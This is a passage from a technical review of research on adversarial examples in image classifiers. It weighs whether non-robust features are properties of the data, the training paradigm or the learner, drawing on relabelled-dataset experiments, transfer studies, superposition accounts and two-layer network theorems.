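The choice of paradigms matters more than the choice between a minimum and an average. With supervised learning alone, the faint patterns in the example score 0.80, not far below the edges. Adding any one of the other three methods lowers their score to 0.50 or less. *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect objectives to differ. In its analysis, diffusion training learns features in a more balanced way than classification training, which favours some over others. It also hypothesizes that diffusion models can learn features that are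 rare or small in magnitude. If that is right for photographs, a diffusion model should be relatively good at picking up faint patterns, so a low diffusion score would be stronger evidence against them than a low contrastive score.

Li and colleagues also ran the reverse comparison, using non-robust data made from contrastive, masked and diffusion models. In each case, the method that had supplied the features learned more from them than the other methods did. Such shortcuts are therefore not limited to supervised learning. A contrastive model's non-robust features also fail the cross-paradigm standard, partly because supervised learners gain little from them.

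The boundaries between paradigms are also unclear. The formal definition treats every combination of algorithm and loss as a paradigm. Xue and colleagues describe supervised contrastive learning, which uses a contrastive loss but treats two different photographs labelled "dog" as a matching pair. This could count as supervised learning, contrastive learning, or a fifth paradigm. A feature that worked in both it and ordinary classification would be a shortcut of one paradigm if it counts as supervised learning, and useful in two paradigms otherwise. Li and colleagues concede that "the distinction between paradigms is not absolute", after finding that adversarial examples made with a stripped-down contrastive loss fooled a classifier more often.

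### What "truly useful" changes

Li and colleagues don't dispute the 2019 measurements, and their own supervised learner did well on non-robust data. But "useful" in 2019 meant correlated with the label, while "truly useful" in 2023 meant that every paradigm in a set can build good representations from the feature. A pattern can easily meet the first condition without meeting the second, so a low cross-paradigm score doesn't refute the original claim that the patterns predict the label.

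A reply could draw on their own text, where they present the new definition as a generalisation and regard the supervised version as too easy to satisfy because of the shared objective. They also qualify their central finding, saying that non-robust features are not as useful in the cross-paradigm sense, but in the title and conclusion they drop that qualification and say that the features are not real.

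Li and colleagues find further support in the fact that adversarial examples made under one paradigm seldom fool models from another, even though self-supervised representations work well for classifying natural images. They explain that theoretical guarantees about natural images don't cover adversarial examples, which don't come from the natural distribution, and they take the contrast as a sign that the attacks exploit shortcuts. But the training images in a non-robust dataset don't come from the natural distribution either. The success of self-supervised learning on ordinary photographs is therefore a weak reason to expect success on these images, even if their faint patterns are informative.

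Which sense of "useful" is better depends on the purpose. Correlation with the label is enough to explain why a classifier is vulnerable, since an attacker needs only a pattern that the classifier uses. The stricter sense matters for the claim that non-robust features, like shape or colour, are a general description of what an image contains.

### How later papers have used the argument

Li and colleagues' paper appeared in the main conference track of NeurIPS 2023, and several later papers have discussed its conclusion without repeating its test. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) cites it as a challenge to the 2019 theory and as a reason to measure how self-supervised models respond to attacks. The study compared seven such models with a supervised one on ImageNet, using encoders trained on natural images. Under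 attack, the supervised model's accuracy fell from 76.1% to an average of 34.5%, a relative loss of 55%. The self-supervised models' relative losses ranged from 46% for MoCoV3, a contrastive method, to 57% for SwAV, which groups images into clusters. Training without labels therefore doesn't remove the vulnerability. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' view that each paradigm has its own shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the shortcuts differ.

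*Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (Lau, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites Li and colleagues for the claim that non-robust features are specific to a task and transfer poorly to other tasks. The claim is broader than the evidence, because Li and colleagues changed how the encoder learned but tested it only on image classification. Lau and colleagues' own experiment kept supervised training and the 2019 type of definition. They trained drone detectors, built relabelled data from them, and found that models trained on the most strongly perturbed data did no better than chance on the original images. Those perturbations changed pixel values by up to half the full range, which anyone would notice, and performance rose as the perturbations became smaller. The result supports the general idea that a model can learn fragile features that aren't useful, but it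 provides little evidence about imperceptible ones.

Other recent work has stayed with the 2019 framework. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* describes the theory as widely accepted and still treats a feature as a function that outputs numbers, one per class. Its test for whether an attack has altered real features of the data is whether the change also affects four more networks, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. Li and colleagues' standard would require more, because all the networks share one objective and could share its shortcuts. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* likewise relies on supervised learners and relabelled images, and treats better-than-chance accuracy on the original test set as sufficient proof that the features are useful.

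Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, call the matter "actively debated". They summarise Li and colleagues as saying that non-robust features are useful only under supervised objectives, which overlooks the experiments with features from self-supervised models. They also object that the debate has concentrated on deliberately perturbed images. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 unaltered images of ImageNet's validation set. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 images, and only the adversarially trained network was right on 2,140. Zhang and colleagues attribute the ordinary network's errors on those 2,140 images to non-robust cues that point to the wrong class. Some of the errors may have other causes, since any two networks disagree on some images, and removing fine detail corrected only 31.8% of them. If the attribution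 is even partly right, features that help a supervised classifier on average also mislead it on some natural images, without any change of paradigm.

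## The view that usefulness depends on data and learner together

Ilyas and colleagues place useful non-robust features in the data, while Li and colleagues attribute their usefulness to the training objective. An intermediate view is that usefulness depends on both the data and the learner. A faint pattern may predict the class in natural photographs, but a given learner may miss it, ignore it or weigh it differently than other learners do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* comes close to this view when it argues that the dataset alone doesn't determine the features, because they are "defined by how the input is processed". The 2019 theory of Ilyas and colleagues is compatible with this view, since it predicted transfer only to classifiers that use the shared features "in a similar manner" and didn't specify how similar different learners are.

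### A toy case

An invented example shows how a pattern can be in the data and still be useless to a learner. Each input consists of two numbers. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

$$x_1\sim\mathcal N(0,1),\qquad x_2=0.05\,y+0.02\,n,\qquad n\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

x1 is pure noise, and x2 is a small signal with even smaller noise. A classifier that uses the sign of x2 as its prediction is right 99.4% of the time, because it errs only when the noise exceeds 2.5 standard deviations in the wrong direction. Yet the variance of x2 is 0.05² + 0.02² = 0.0029, about 0.3% of the total.

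x2 is a useful, non-robust feature by the 2019 definition. Once scaled to variance 1, it has a correlation of 0.93 with the label. An adversary allowed to shift x2 by 0.1 can move a typical value from 0.05 to −0.05, which changes the correlation to −0.93 and reverses almost every prediction.

A supervised learner will learn to use x2, because nothing else lowers its loss. A linear autoencoder compresses each input to a single number and is trained to reconstruct both x1 and x2 from it. Its mean squared error is 0.0029 if it keeps x1 and 1 if it keeps x2, so it keeps x1. A linear probe trained on its output then scores 50%, the same as guessing.

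Small changes to the set-up reverse this result. An autoencoder with a two-number code retains x2 as well, and the probe reaches 99.4%. Multiplying x2 by 100 raises its variance to 29, so the one-number autoencoder keeps it too, but a shift of 0.1 no longer does much harm. In this example, the small scale of x2 makes it easy to attack and also means that discarding it adds little reconstruction error. A contrastive learner might favour x2 even at its original scale if the two views of an input shared x2 and differed in x1.

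Real encoders are non-linear and output hundreds of numbers, so the toy case only shows what is possible. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues found a similar dependence on the model in a more realistic setting in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). They derived conditions on the data under which adversarial examples must transfer between simple models, and constructed cases where they don't transfer. In one case, they added XOR patterns to images of handwritten digits, as *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) describes. In an XOR pattern, the label depends on whether two parts match, so neither part is informative alone. A quadratic model can use the pattern by multiplying the two parts, but a linear model can't. Adversarial examples for either model failed to fool the other.

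### Shared patterns, different mistakes

Waseda and colleagues studied the mistakes a second network makes when an adversarial example fools it too. If the source model classifies an altered image of a cat as a dog, the second network may do the same, which they call a same mistake, or it may classify the image as a frog, a different mistake. The 2019 theory explains same mistakes, because both networks can respond to the same dog patterns. Waseda and colleagues proposed that different mistakes can also come from non-robust features. The altered image may contain faint patterns of both dogs and frogs, and the two networks may weigh them differently.

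They first counted the mistakes on three small image sets: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and STL-10 (96-by-96 photographs). Networks mostly made the same mistakes as each other. But even networks with the same architecture and starting weights sometimes made different mistakes, at a rate of around 20% for one single-step attack on STL-10. Larger perturbations led to more of the same mistakes without reducing the number of different ones.

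To test their explanation, they attacked two networks at once. For each training image they drew two random target classes, say "dog" for network 1 and "frog" for network 2, and minimised the sum of the two losses:

$$\underset{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\;L(F_1(x'),t_1)+L(F_2(x'),t_2).$$

On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, over 90% of the images fooled both networks as intended. Waseda and colleagues then built two relabelled datasets from the same altered images, one with the labels t1 and one with the labels t2, and trained new networks on each.

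| Networks attacked (CIFAR-10) | Labels | ResNet-18 learner | VGG-16 learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | target for ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | target for VGG-16 | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| two ResNet-18s, same starting weights | target for network 1 | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| two ResNet-18s, same starting weights | target for network 2 | 59.2% | 58.9% |

The accuracies are for natural test images. In most cases a learner could use either set of labels, so the same pictures contained useful patterns for two different classes. The target classes were random, as in D_rand, where Goh had found leakage of robust features, so such leakage may account for part of the accuracy.

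The exception is the dataset with labels for VGG-16, an older type of convolutional network. Another VGG-16 trained on it classified 71.0% of natural images correctly, while a ResNet-18 trained on the same pictures and labels reached 10.2%. Waseda and colleagues count this as better than the 10% expected from guessing, but on 10,000 test images a difference of 0.2 points is within chance. The same patterns were very useful to one learner and useless to another, as the intermediate view predicts. But the result may not generalise. Waseda and colleagues report a single accuracy for each combination, and in the corresponding STL-10 experiment the ResNet-18 learned well from the VGG-16 labels, reaching 53.7%.

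If networks differ in the patterns they use, an attack on several networks at once should rely more on the patterns they share. Waseda and colleagues attacked 5,000 images using either a ResNet-18 alone or a ResNet-18 together with a third network, then tested the images on a VGG-16. Adding the third network raised the number of images on which the VGG-16 made the same mistake as the ResNet-18 from 426 to 842, and lowered the number on which it made a different mistake from 250 to 216. They take the fall in different mistakes as confirmation of the prediction, but the joint attack also fooled the ResNet-18 much less often. Among the images that did fool the ResNet-18, the share of different mistakes rose slightly, from 5.5% to 7.2%. The increase in same mistakes is stronger evidence, since their share rose from 9% to 28%.

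*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* reports that adversarial examples made with a slightly robust source model fooled other architectures more often than those made with an ordinary one, especially when the attack aimed at a particular class. Its explanation is that different networks share more robust features than non-robust ones.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Waseda and colleagues don't claim that every mistake comes from non-robust features, and Nakkiran had already produced adversarial examples that don't seem to contain any. Nakkiran's starting point was that the gradient that moves a cat towards "dog" probably has two parts. One follows patterns that real dogs have, and the other exploits peculiarities of the network under attack. To keep only the peculiarities, Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18s from different random starting weights and minimised

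$$L(f,x,t)+\mathbb E_i\big[L(f_i,x,y)\big].$$

The first term makes the attacked network f classify the image as the target class t, "dog". The second makes the ten other networks f_i keep classifying it as the true class y, "cat". The attack still fooled f on about 99% of images. Nakkiran then tested the attack on a newly trained network and used it to build a version of D_det.

| Limit on the change | Attack | Fools a new network | Learner's correct answers | Learner's shifted answers |
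|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per pixel value | ordinary PGD | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| 8/255 per pixel value | Nakkiran's | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| ℓ2 distance of 2.5 | ordinary PGD | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| ℓ2 distance of 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A learner trained on these images classified most real cats as "dog", as expected if it had learned only from the visible content. But the second term of the loss may also have strengthened faint cat patterns, because they help the ten networks keep classifying the images as "cat". Those patterns are labeled "dog" in D_det, which would make the learner even more likely to classify real cats as "dog". The low accuracy alone therefore doesn't prove that the images lacked dog patterns.

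*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* addresses most of this gap by repeating the experiment with random labels as well as with the fixed shift. With random labels, cat patterns don't predict any particular label, so they can't mislead the learner. The learner's accuracy was 11.3%, close to guessing, compared with 62.0% for the ordinary version of D_rand. With the fixed shift, accuracy was 7.8%, compared with 33.4% for the ordinary D_det.

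In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues point out that Nakkiran's result supports a link between how well perturbations transfer to other networks and how much a new network learns from them, because a new network learned nothing from the perturbations that fooled no other network. Nakkiran's dataset falls close to the trend between transfer and learning that they had found across architectures.

Nakkiran also designed a task whose data contain no fragile pattern to learn. The images are all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and a random 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can solve the task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its answer on almost every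 test image. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The distribution was the same in both cases, so the vulnerability came from how long the network trained and the wrong labels it memorised.

This example makes it awkward to call non-robust features a property of the data. Nakkiran adds that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same value on all the data and differs only at points just outside it. For instance, a function could equal average brightness on every image in the distribution but change sign after a tiny perturbation. That function and average brightness are equally useful by the 2019 definition, and only the learner determines which one a network computes.

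### Measuring features and bugs

Standard attacks could produce a mixture of feature-based examples and bugs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimates the mixture with its four retrained versions of the attacked network. If f̃ is their average output, the score is

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{src})\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho}.$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ, and ρ is its average over pairs of natural images from the original and target classes. For a cat altered to look like a "dog", a score of 1 means the four networks' class probabilities differ as much between the altered cat and the original as they do, on average, between real dogs and real cats. A score near 0 means the alteration hardly changes their probabilities, so the example is a bug of the attacked network.

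For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.10 when each pixel value could change by 1/255. That share fell to 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Very weak attacks thus relied mostly on bugs, and stronger ones on patterns that other networks shared. Altering the shared patterns took an average ℓ2 change of 0.38. Ilyas and colleagues allowed a larger change, 0.5, for their relabelled datasets, which fits with learners having found something useful in those datasets.

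A separate check supports the distinction. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, the attacked network still assigned the target label to 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples, but to only 3.9% of those made with Nakkiran's method. It assigned 85.7% of the latter to their original class.

The paper also changed the learner while keeping the data the same. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a model towards weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change a little. With SAM, the share of low scores at 1/255 dropped from 64.3% to 27.8%, but altering the shared patterns still took an average change of 0.38. Adversarial training raised that average to 1.61. Bugs and fragile features therefore respond to different changes in training.

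The same measure qualifies Ilyas and colleagues' claim that changing the images alone can make a network robust. In the paper's experiment, a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on a dataset built from an adversarially trained model's features classified only 2.0% of images correctly under attack at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained model itself. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks had scores below 0.10, though one might expect them to be bugs if the dataset had contained only robust features. The paper concludes that robust features contain fragile parts that are useful on their own, and that ordinary training learns these again.

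The measure counts anything the four networks share as a feature of the data, a weakness that matters for the intermediate view. Waseda and colleagues' patterns for VGG-16 could score high with four VGG-16s and low with four ResNet-18s. The paper acknowledges that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum, and that its assumption may fail for some architectures and datasets.

### Superposition

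These experiments don't explain why a network would be sensitive to faint patterns. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the main cause may be how networks store information. In their account, a feature is a direction in a network's activations that represents some property of the input, such as fur or wheels. A network often has more properties to represent than it has dimensions. It can still store them if few are present at once, but their directions can't all be at right angles. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly activates others.

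Suppose 400 other features each overlap with the "dog" feature by 0.1, and an attacker raises every one of them by 0.01. The dog feature appears to rise by 400 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.4, although the change has a length of only 0.01 × √400 = 0.2. Natural images rarely activate so many overlapping features in the same direction, so ordinary training doesn't protect against this attack. The change would look like noise to a person, since most of it has nothing to do with dogs.

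Gorton and Lewis tested how superposition relates to adversarial vulnerability in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the training data increased superposition, and vulnerability rose with it, except for a dip when the network stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced superposition.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can yet control superposition there. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to express a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The autoencoders reconstructed activations better for adversarially trained ResNet-18s than for ordinary ones, which Gorton and Lewis read as a sign of less superposition. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. That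 fits their account, but a sparse autoencoder might also need more features to describe any activations unlike those it was trained on.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. The effect depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. The paper reports that when the task is simple and the network has capacity to spare, the number of features it effectively represents can grow while robustness improves. In those cases, reduced superposition can't explain the improvement.

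Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make a more limited claim, that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it. They also connect it to the data. In their small linear networks, correlations in the inputs influence which features overlap, and the overlaps determine the best attack. To move an input from class j to class k, the attacker should change it in proportion to

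$$W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j),$$

where W_e is the matrix that compresses the input and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The perturbations that PGD found were close to this prediction, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. Attacks transferred to another network only 5% of the time when the two arranged their features differently, but 98% of the time when the arrangements were alike.

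A superposition account still has to explain why learners trained on D_det came to recognise real dogs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves, but they didn't train a learner to check. In Stevinson and colleagues' formula, if the class directions have equal length, the best attack towards "dog" also slightly raises the genuine evidence for "dog", along with many unrelated features. A learner could pick up that evidence if the unrelated features didn't obscure it.

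### What changes with the learner

The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict for a newly trained network. If an adversarial example exploits a bug, even a network with the same architecture but new starting weights should resist it and learn nothing from it. If the example contains non-robust features, a new network should usually misclassify it and be able to learn from it, though Waseda and colleagues' results suggest that the new network may make a different mistake. Superposition predicts either outcome, depending on whether the new network overlaps the same features.

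This is a problem for the 2026 measure. If several networks share the same overlaps, an attack that works through interference will affect all of them and score as a manipulation of data features, even if most of the perturbation is unrelated to the target class. Training on relabelled images is a better test, because interference alone shouldn't help a learner recognise real images of dogs.

The accounts also imply different remedies. Gorton and Lewis's account implies that a network with enough dimensions to keep its features apart should be less vulnerable. But in Ilyas and colleagues' Gaussian model, even a classifier with no errors remains vulnerable because of the shape of the data. Extra dimensions wouldn't obviously help with Nakkiran's black and white images either, where the network needs only brightness and the vulnerability comes from memorising wrong labels. Gorton and Lewis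 could reply that the memorised images are themselves features that must share the network's limited dimensions, but they didn't test such a case.

The learners in these image experiments were all supervised, so a new training objective is a larger change than any tested in them. Gorton and Lewis's small networks learned without labels, by reconstructing their inputs, and were still vulnerable to adversarial examples. A self-supervised encoder could therefore have its own adversarial examples yet learn little from perturbations made for a supervised classifier, either because its features overlap differently or because it discards the pattern, as the toy autoencoder does.

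Li and colleagues would also expect such an encoder to learn little, but they attribute this to the paradigm. On the intermediate view, the result should also vary within a paradigm. A wider encoder, different random crops or a stronger perturbation could make the same kind of pattern useful to a method that had failed to learn from it.

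## Whether other architectures learn from the same images

If usefulness depends partly on the learner, some architectures should learn more than others from the same altered images, even when all of them train with labels. The simplest test changes only the learner, using the same source model and images throughout. A separate experiment keeps the learner fixed and changes the source model to test whether the useful patterns come from what that model has learned.

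### Five learners, one source model

Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make the dataset D_det, then trained five architectures on the dataset. VGG-16 is a plain stack of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Inception-v3 applies filters of several sizes side by side. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 have residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of the earlier layers in its block.

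The learners classified between 25% and 50% of natural test images correctly, with VGG-16 at the lower end and ResNet-50 at the upper end. Random guessing on 10,000 images would almost never exceed 11% accuracy, and a learner that relied on the visible content of D_det would score below 10%. All five architectures therefore learned patterns that help classify natural photographs from perturbations computed for a single ResNet-50.

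For each architecture, Ilyas and colleagues also took a network trained on natural images and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. The rates ranged from 60% to 100%, and the architectures that were easier to fool also learned more from D_det. The two measurements come from different networks, so the procedure doesn't guarantee that they agree. Their agreement fits the 2019 explanation that adversarial examples transfer because networks share non-robust features.

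At Nakkiran's suggestion, they repeated the comparison with a stricter count, where an attack succeeds only if the network predicts the target class. Under the looser count, a cat altered towards "dog" also counts as a success when VGG-16 calls it a frog, which is little evidence that VGG-16 recognises the dog patterns. The relationship held under the stricter count too.

Five points are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, however. If the two rankings agreed completely, some relationship is likely, since chance alone would produce that agreement once in 120 times. But the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.95 over five independent points runs from about 0.42 to 0.997, and the five architectures aren't independent, since two are ResNets. VGG-16 also lies far from the others, so it could produce a high correlation by itself, even if the other four were in no particular order.

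Nakkiran's non-transferable perturbations fit the same trend, but that data point differs from the others in how Nakkiran altered the images, not in architecture. It is therefore not evidence about whether architectures differ.

The design is also ambiguous because the source was always a ResNet-50. VGG-16 may be bad at learning non-robust features in general, or only those a ResNet-50 uses. Making D_det with a VGG-16 and training the same five architectures on it would separate the two possibilities. If VGG-16 then did best, the graph would be measuring similarity to the source. Ilyas and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes and augmentation to find the training settings they list for D_det. If they chose those settings for the ResNet-50 and reused them, the other architectures were also at a disadvantage.

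The evidence for the feature-matched datasets is a single sentence. Ilyas and colleagues state that they got "the same results" on D_NR, and on its counterpart made with an adversarially trained model, when the learner's architecture differed from the source model's. They give this as a check that the altered images don't simply encode the source model's weights, which would be of little use to a network with a different architecture. They don't name the architectures or give accuracies, so it is unclear whether VGG-16 also lagged behind on these datasets.

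Whether architectures share these patterns also matters for attacks on training data, as Nakkiran pointed out. A network trained on cats altered towards "deer" and labelled "deer" learns to recognise real deer. If someone moves every label in D_det back by one class, the altered cats are labelled "cat" again and the dataset looks normal. But the network can still learn the same patterns under different names, so it tends to call real deer "cats", real cats "birds" and real dogs "deer". With the 2019 numbers, an attacker who altered every CIFAR-10 training image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 could make the resulting network give such shifted answers 43.7% of the time. An attacker usually doesn't know which architecture the victim will train, but the five-architecture experiment suggests that the attack would still work among convolutional networks, though less well on a VGG-16.

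### Why VGG lags behind

Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, took the graph as a measure of how well each architecture captures non-robust features, and connected VGG's low position to a puzzle about neural style transfer. Researchers had long known that VGG networks do style transfer much better than ResNets. The technique repaints one picture in the style of another. An optimiser changes the pixels until a trained network's activations match the content of the first picture and the style of the second.

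Nakano proposes that the optimiser, like an attacker, changes the image in whatever way most easily produces the activations it needs. With a ResNet, faint patterns that people don't see can be enough, so the activations match but the picture looks wrong. If a VGG network responds less to such patterns, the optimiser has to make visible changes. To test this, Nakano ran the same style-transfer method with an ordinary ResNet-50, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and an ordinary VGG-19. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 gave much better pictures than the ordinary one, as the explanation predicts.

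But that result shows only that ignoring non-robust features helps a ResNet, not that VGG networks succeed for the same reason. *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* reports that VGG also transfers style more faithfully than ResNet when both networks have random weights. An untrained network has learned no features, so something else must account for at least that part of the gap. The paper attributes ResNet's weaker results to its residual connections, which VGG lacks. It finds that these connections produce feature maps with low entropy, meaning that the activity is concentrated in a few places.

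Waseda and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 jointly, and on CIFAR-10 a VGG-16 learned more than a ResNet-18 from the resulting images with both sets of labels. This also makes a general weakness in VGG less likely. The VGG-16 may have done so well because the attack had optimised the images for both networks, unlike the 2019 images. VGG's low score in 2019 was probably due more to its difference from a ResNet-50 than to an inability to use faint patterns.

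Individual components of an architecture may matter too. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021) studied batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using their average and spread over a batch of images. They concluded that it makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples but reduces transfer. If networks with batch normalisation rely more on non-robust features, one might expect more transfer, as in the five-architecture graph. The two findings are compatible if other networks don't share the additional features.

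### The control with a robust source model

Ilyas and colleagues also remade D_rand and D_det using gradients from an adversarially trained source model. They kept the same photographs, labelling rules and distance limit of 0.5.

| Source model | D_rand: correct answers | D_det: correct answers | D_det: shifted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarial training | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

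The control tests whether the procedure for building D_det itself produces the surprising accuracy. The fixed labelling rule, for instance, keeps the classes separate, so a network could learn good visual features from the dataset and lack only the right names. But both rows of the table use the same rule, and learners gave the correct answers only when the perturbations came from a model that used non-robust features. With the robust source, they applied the shifted names to real photographs, as one would expect of a network that goes by what the pictures show.

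The 25.2% on D_rand is still well above chance, probably because robust features leaked. The accuracy is close to what Goh's linear classifier got from such features on the ordinary D_rand, and the advantage over chance disappears on D_det. Ilyas and colleagues also found that with the robust source, accuracy on natural images fell during training. They report the value at the end of training, so learners had done better at some earlier point.

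The comparison is imperfect because the robust source changes how often the attack works as well as which features it uses. Under attack with a budget of 0.5, the adversarially trained network still classified 70.90% of test images correctly, whereas the ordinary network got none right. Most images in the robust version of D_det therefore probably never fooled their own source model. Raising the budget until the attacks succeeded would start to alter the visible content, so learning from those changes would no longer be evidence about faint patterns.

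A high transfer rate isn't by itself evidence of shared non-robust features, because attacks can also transfer by changing robust ones. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 convolutional networks and vision transformers and found that adversarially trained source models produced more transferable attacks than ordinary ones. Going by the five-architecture graph, images made with such models should also be better to learn from, which seems to conflict with the findings above. The choice of target networks may explain the conflict. One of the paper's comparisons uses only adversarially trained targets, which rely little on non-robust features. An attack has to change robust features to fool them, and robust source models are good at producing those changes.

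### Networks with a single hidden layer

All the learners so far are deep convolutional networks. Kumano and colleagues studied a much simpler one mathematically, a network with one hidden layer and two classes, +1 and −1. They assume that the training images x₁ to x_N are nearly at right angles to one another when treated as lists of numbers. An earlier theorem by Frei and colleagues then implies that the network, after training for long enough, classifies a new image z by the sign of

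$$f_{bdy}(z)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lambda_n\,y_n\,\langle x_n,z\rangle .$$

Here ⟨x_n, z⟩ is the inner product, which measures how similar z is to the n-th training image, and the λ_n are positive weights. In effect, the network compares z with every training image and adds up the results, counting dogs as positive and cats as negative.

An attacker who wants to move this sum towards an assigned label, written y_n^adv, adds the perturbation

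$$\eta_n=\varepsilon\,y_n^{adv}\,\frac{\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k}{\big\|\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k\big\|}.$$

For the label "dog", this is a faint blend of all the dog training images minus all the cat training images, and it looks like noise.

A second network trained on the altered images follows a rule of the same form, with x_n + η_n in place of x_n and the assigned labels in place of the true ones. The assigned label now appears twice in front of each perturbation, once because the attacker aimed at it and once because the learner trains on it. Since (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1, the labels cancel out and all the perturbations add up in the same direction. After division by the sum of the weights, the new rule is the sign of

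$$\frac{\sum_n\lambda_n^{adv}\,y_n^{adv}\,\langle x_n,z\rangle}{\sum_n\lambda_n^{adv}}\;+\;\varepsilon\,\frac{f_{bdy}(z)}{\big\|\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n\big\|}.$$

The left-hand term comes from the visible content with its wrong labels. The right-hand term is the original network's rule multiplied by a positive number. When the labels are random, the contributions from the visible content mostly cancel one another, but those from the perturbations don't. For a test image that weakly resembles all the training images, Kumano and colleagues show that the left-hand term is at most of order d/N and the right-hand term is of order d/√N, where d is the number of pixel values and N is the number of training images. The ratio of the right-hand term to the left-hand term therefore grows with √N. The argument can fail for a test image that closely resembles a few training images and has little in common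 with the rest.

This result suggests why architecture might matter less than expected. The perturbations share a direction that correlates with the label, and any learner that picks up consistent differences between two classes could find it. In a deep network, however, the best perturbation varies from image to image, so the consistent part may be smaller. The theorem also assumes that the source and the learner are the same kind of model, so it doesn't directly cover a change of architecture.

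The theorem doesn't cover D_det either, which is the stronger evidence for non-robust features. With two classes and every label reversed, the visible content no longer cancels out and consistently pushes the learner toward the wrong class. In the simple case where all images have the same length R and all weights are equal, the perturbations outweigh this content only if ε is larger than R/√N, but the theorem's conditions keep ε below that value. To handle reversed labels, Kumano and colleagues must also assume that ordinary classifiers concentrate on non-robust features, which is close to what the 2019 experiment was meant to establish.

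The assumption about right angles is also very strict. For images of equal length, it requires the cosine of the angle between any two to be below 1/(3N). With CIFAR-10's N = 50,000 training images, that is less than 1 in 150,000, while even two random directions in a space of d = 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.018. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions limit the perturbation size ε to the order of √(d/N), whereas researchers typically use perturbations of the order of √d, which for CIFAR-10 is more than 200 times larger, ignoring constants.

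In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) remove part of this restriction. They assume a wide network with two layers of weights and prove, for any data distribution, that perturbations contain enough class-specific information for a new network to generalise from, and that its predictions match those of a network trained on correctly labelled, unaltered images.

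Because that result holds for any distribution, it can't depend on anything particular to photographs, which weakens it as evidence that non-robust features belong to the data. In one experiment in the earlier paper, the "natural" data were random noise with random labels, so there was no pattern to discover. The source network memorised the labels. A second network, trained on different noise images that had been altered by attacks on the first, recovered 99% of those labels when there were 10,000 input dimensions and 10,000 altered images. Without the perturbations, its accuracy stayed at about 50%. As with Wallace's random points, the second network learned what the first had memorised. The theorems explain how a learner can acquire a source model's rule through perturbations, but whether that rule reflects anything true about dogs depends on what the source model learned from real pictures.

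### Perturbations on noise

In some experiments, Kumano and colleagues placed the perturbations on uniform random noise instead of photographs. Using noise prevents leakage that is hard to rule out with photographs, such as when a frog picture labelled "horse" also has a horse in the background. The theory also predicts better results on noise, because noise images have almost nothing in common with any test image and so can't mislead the learner much.

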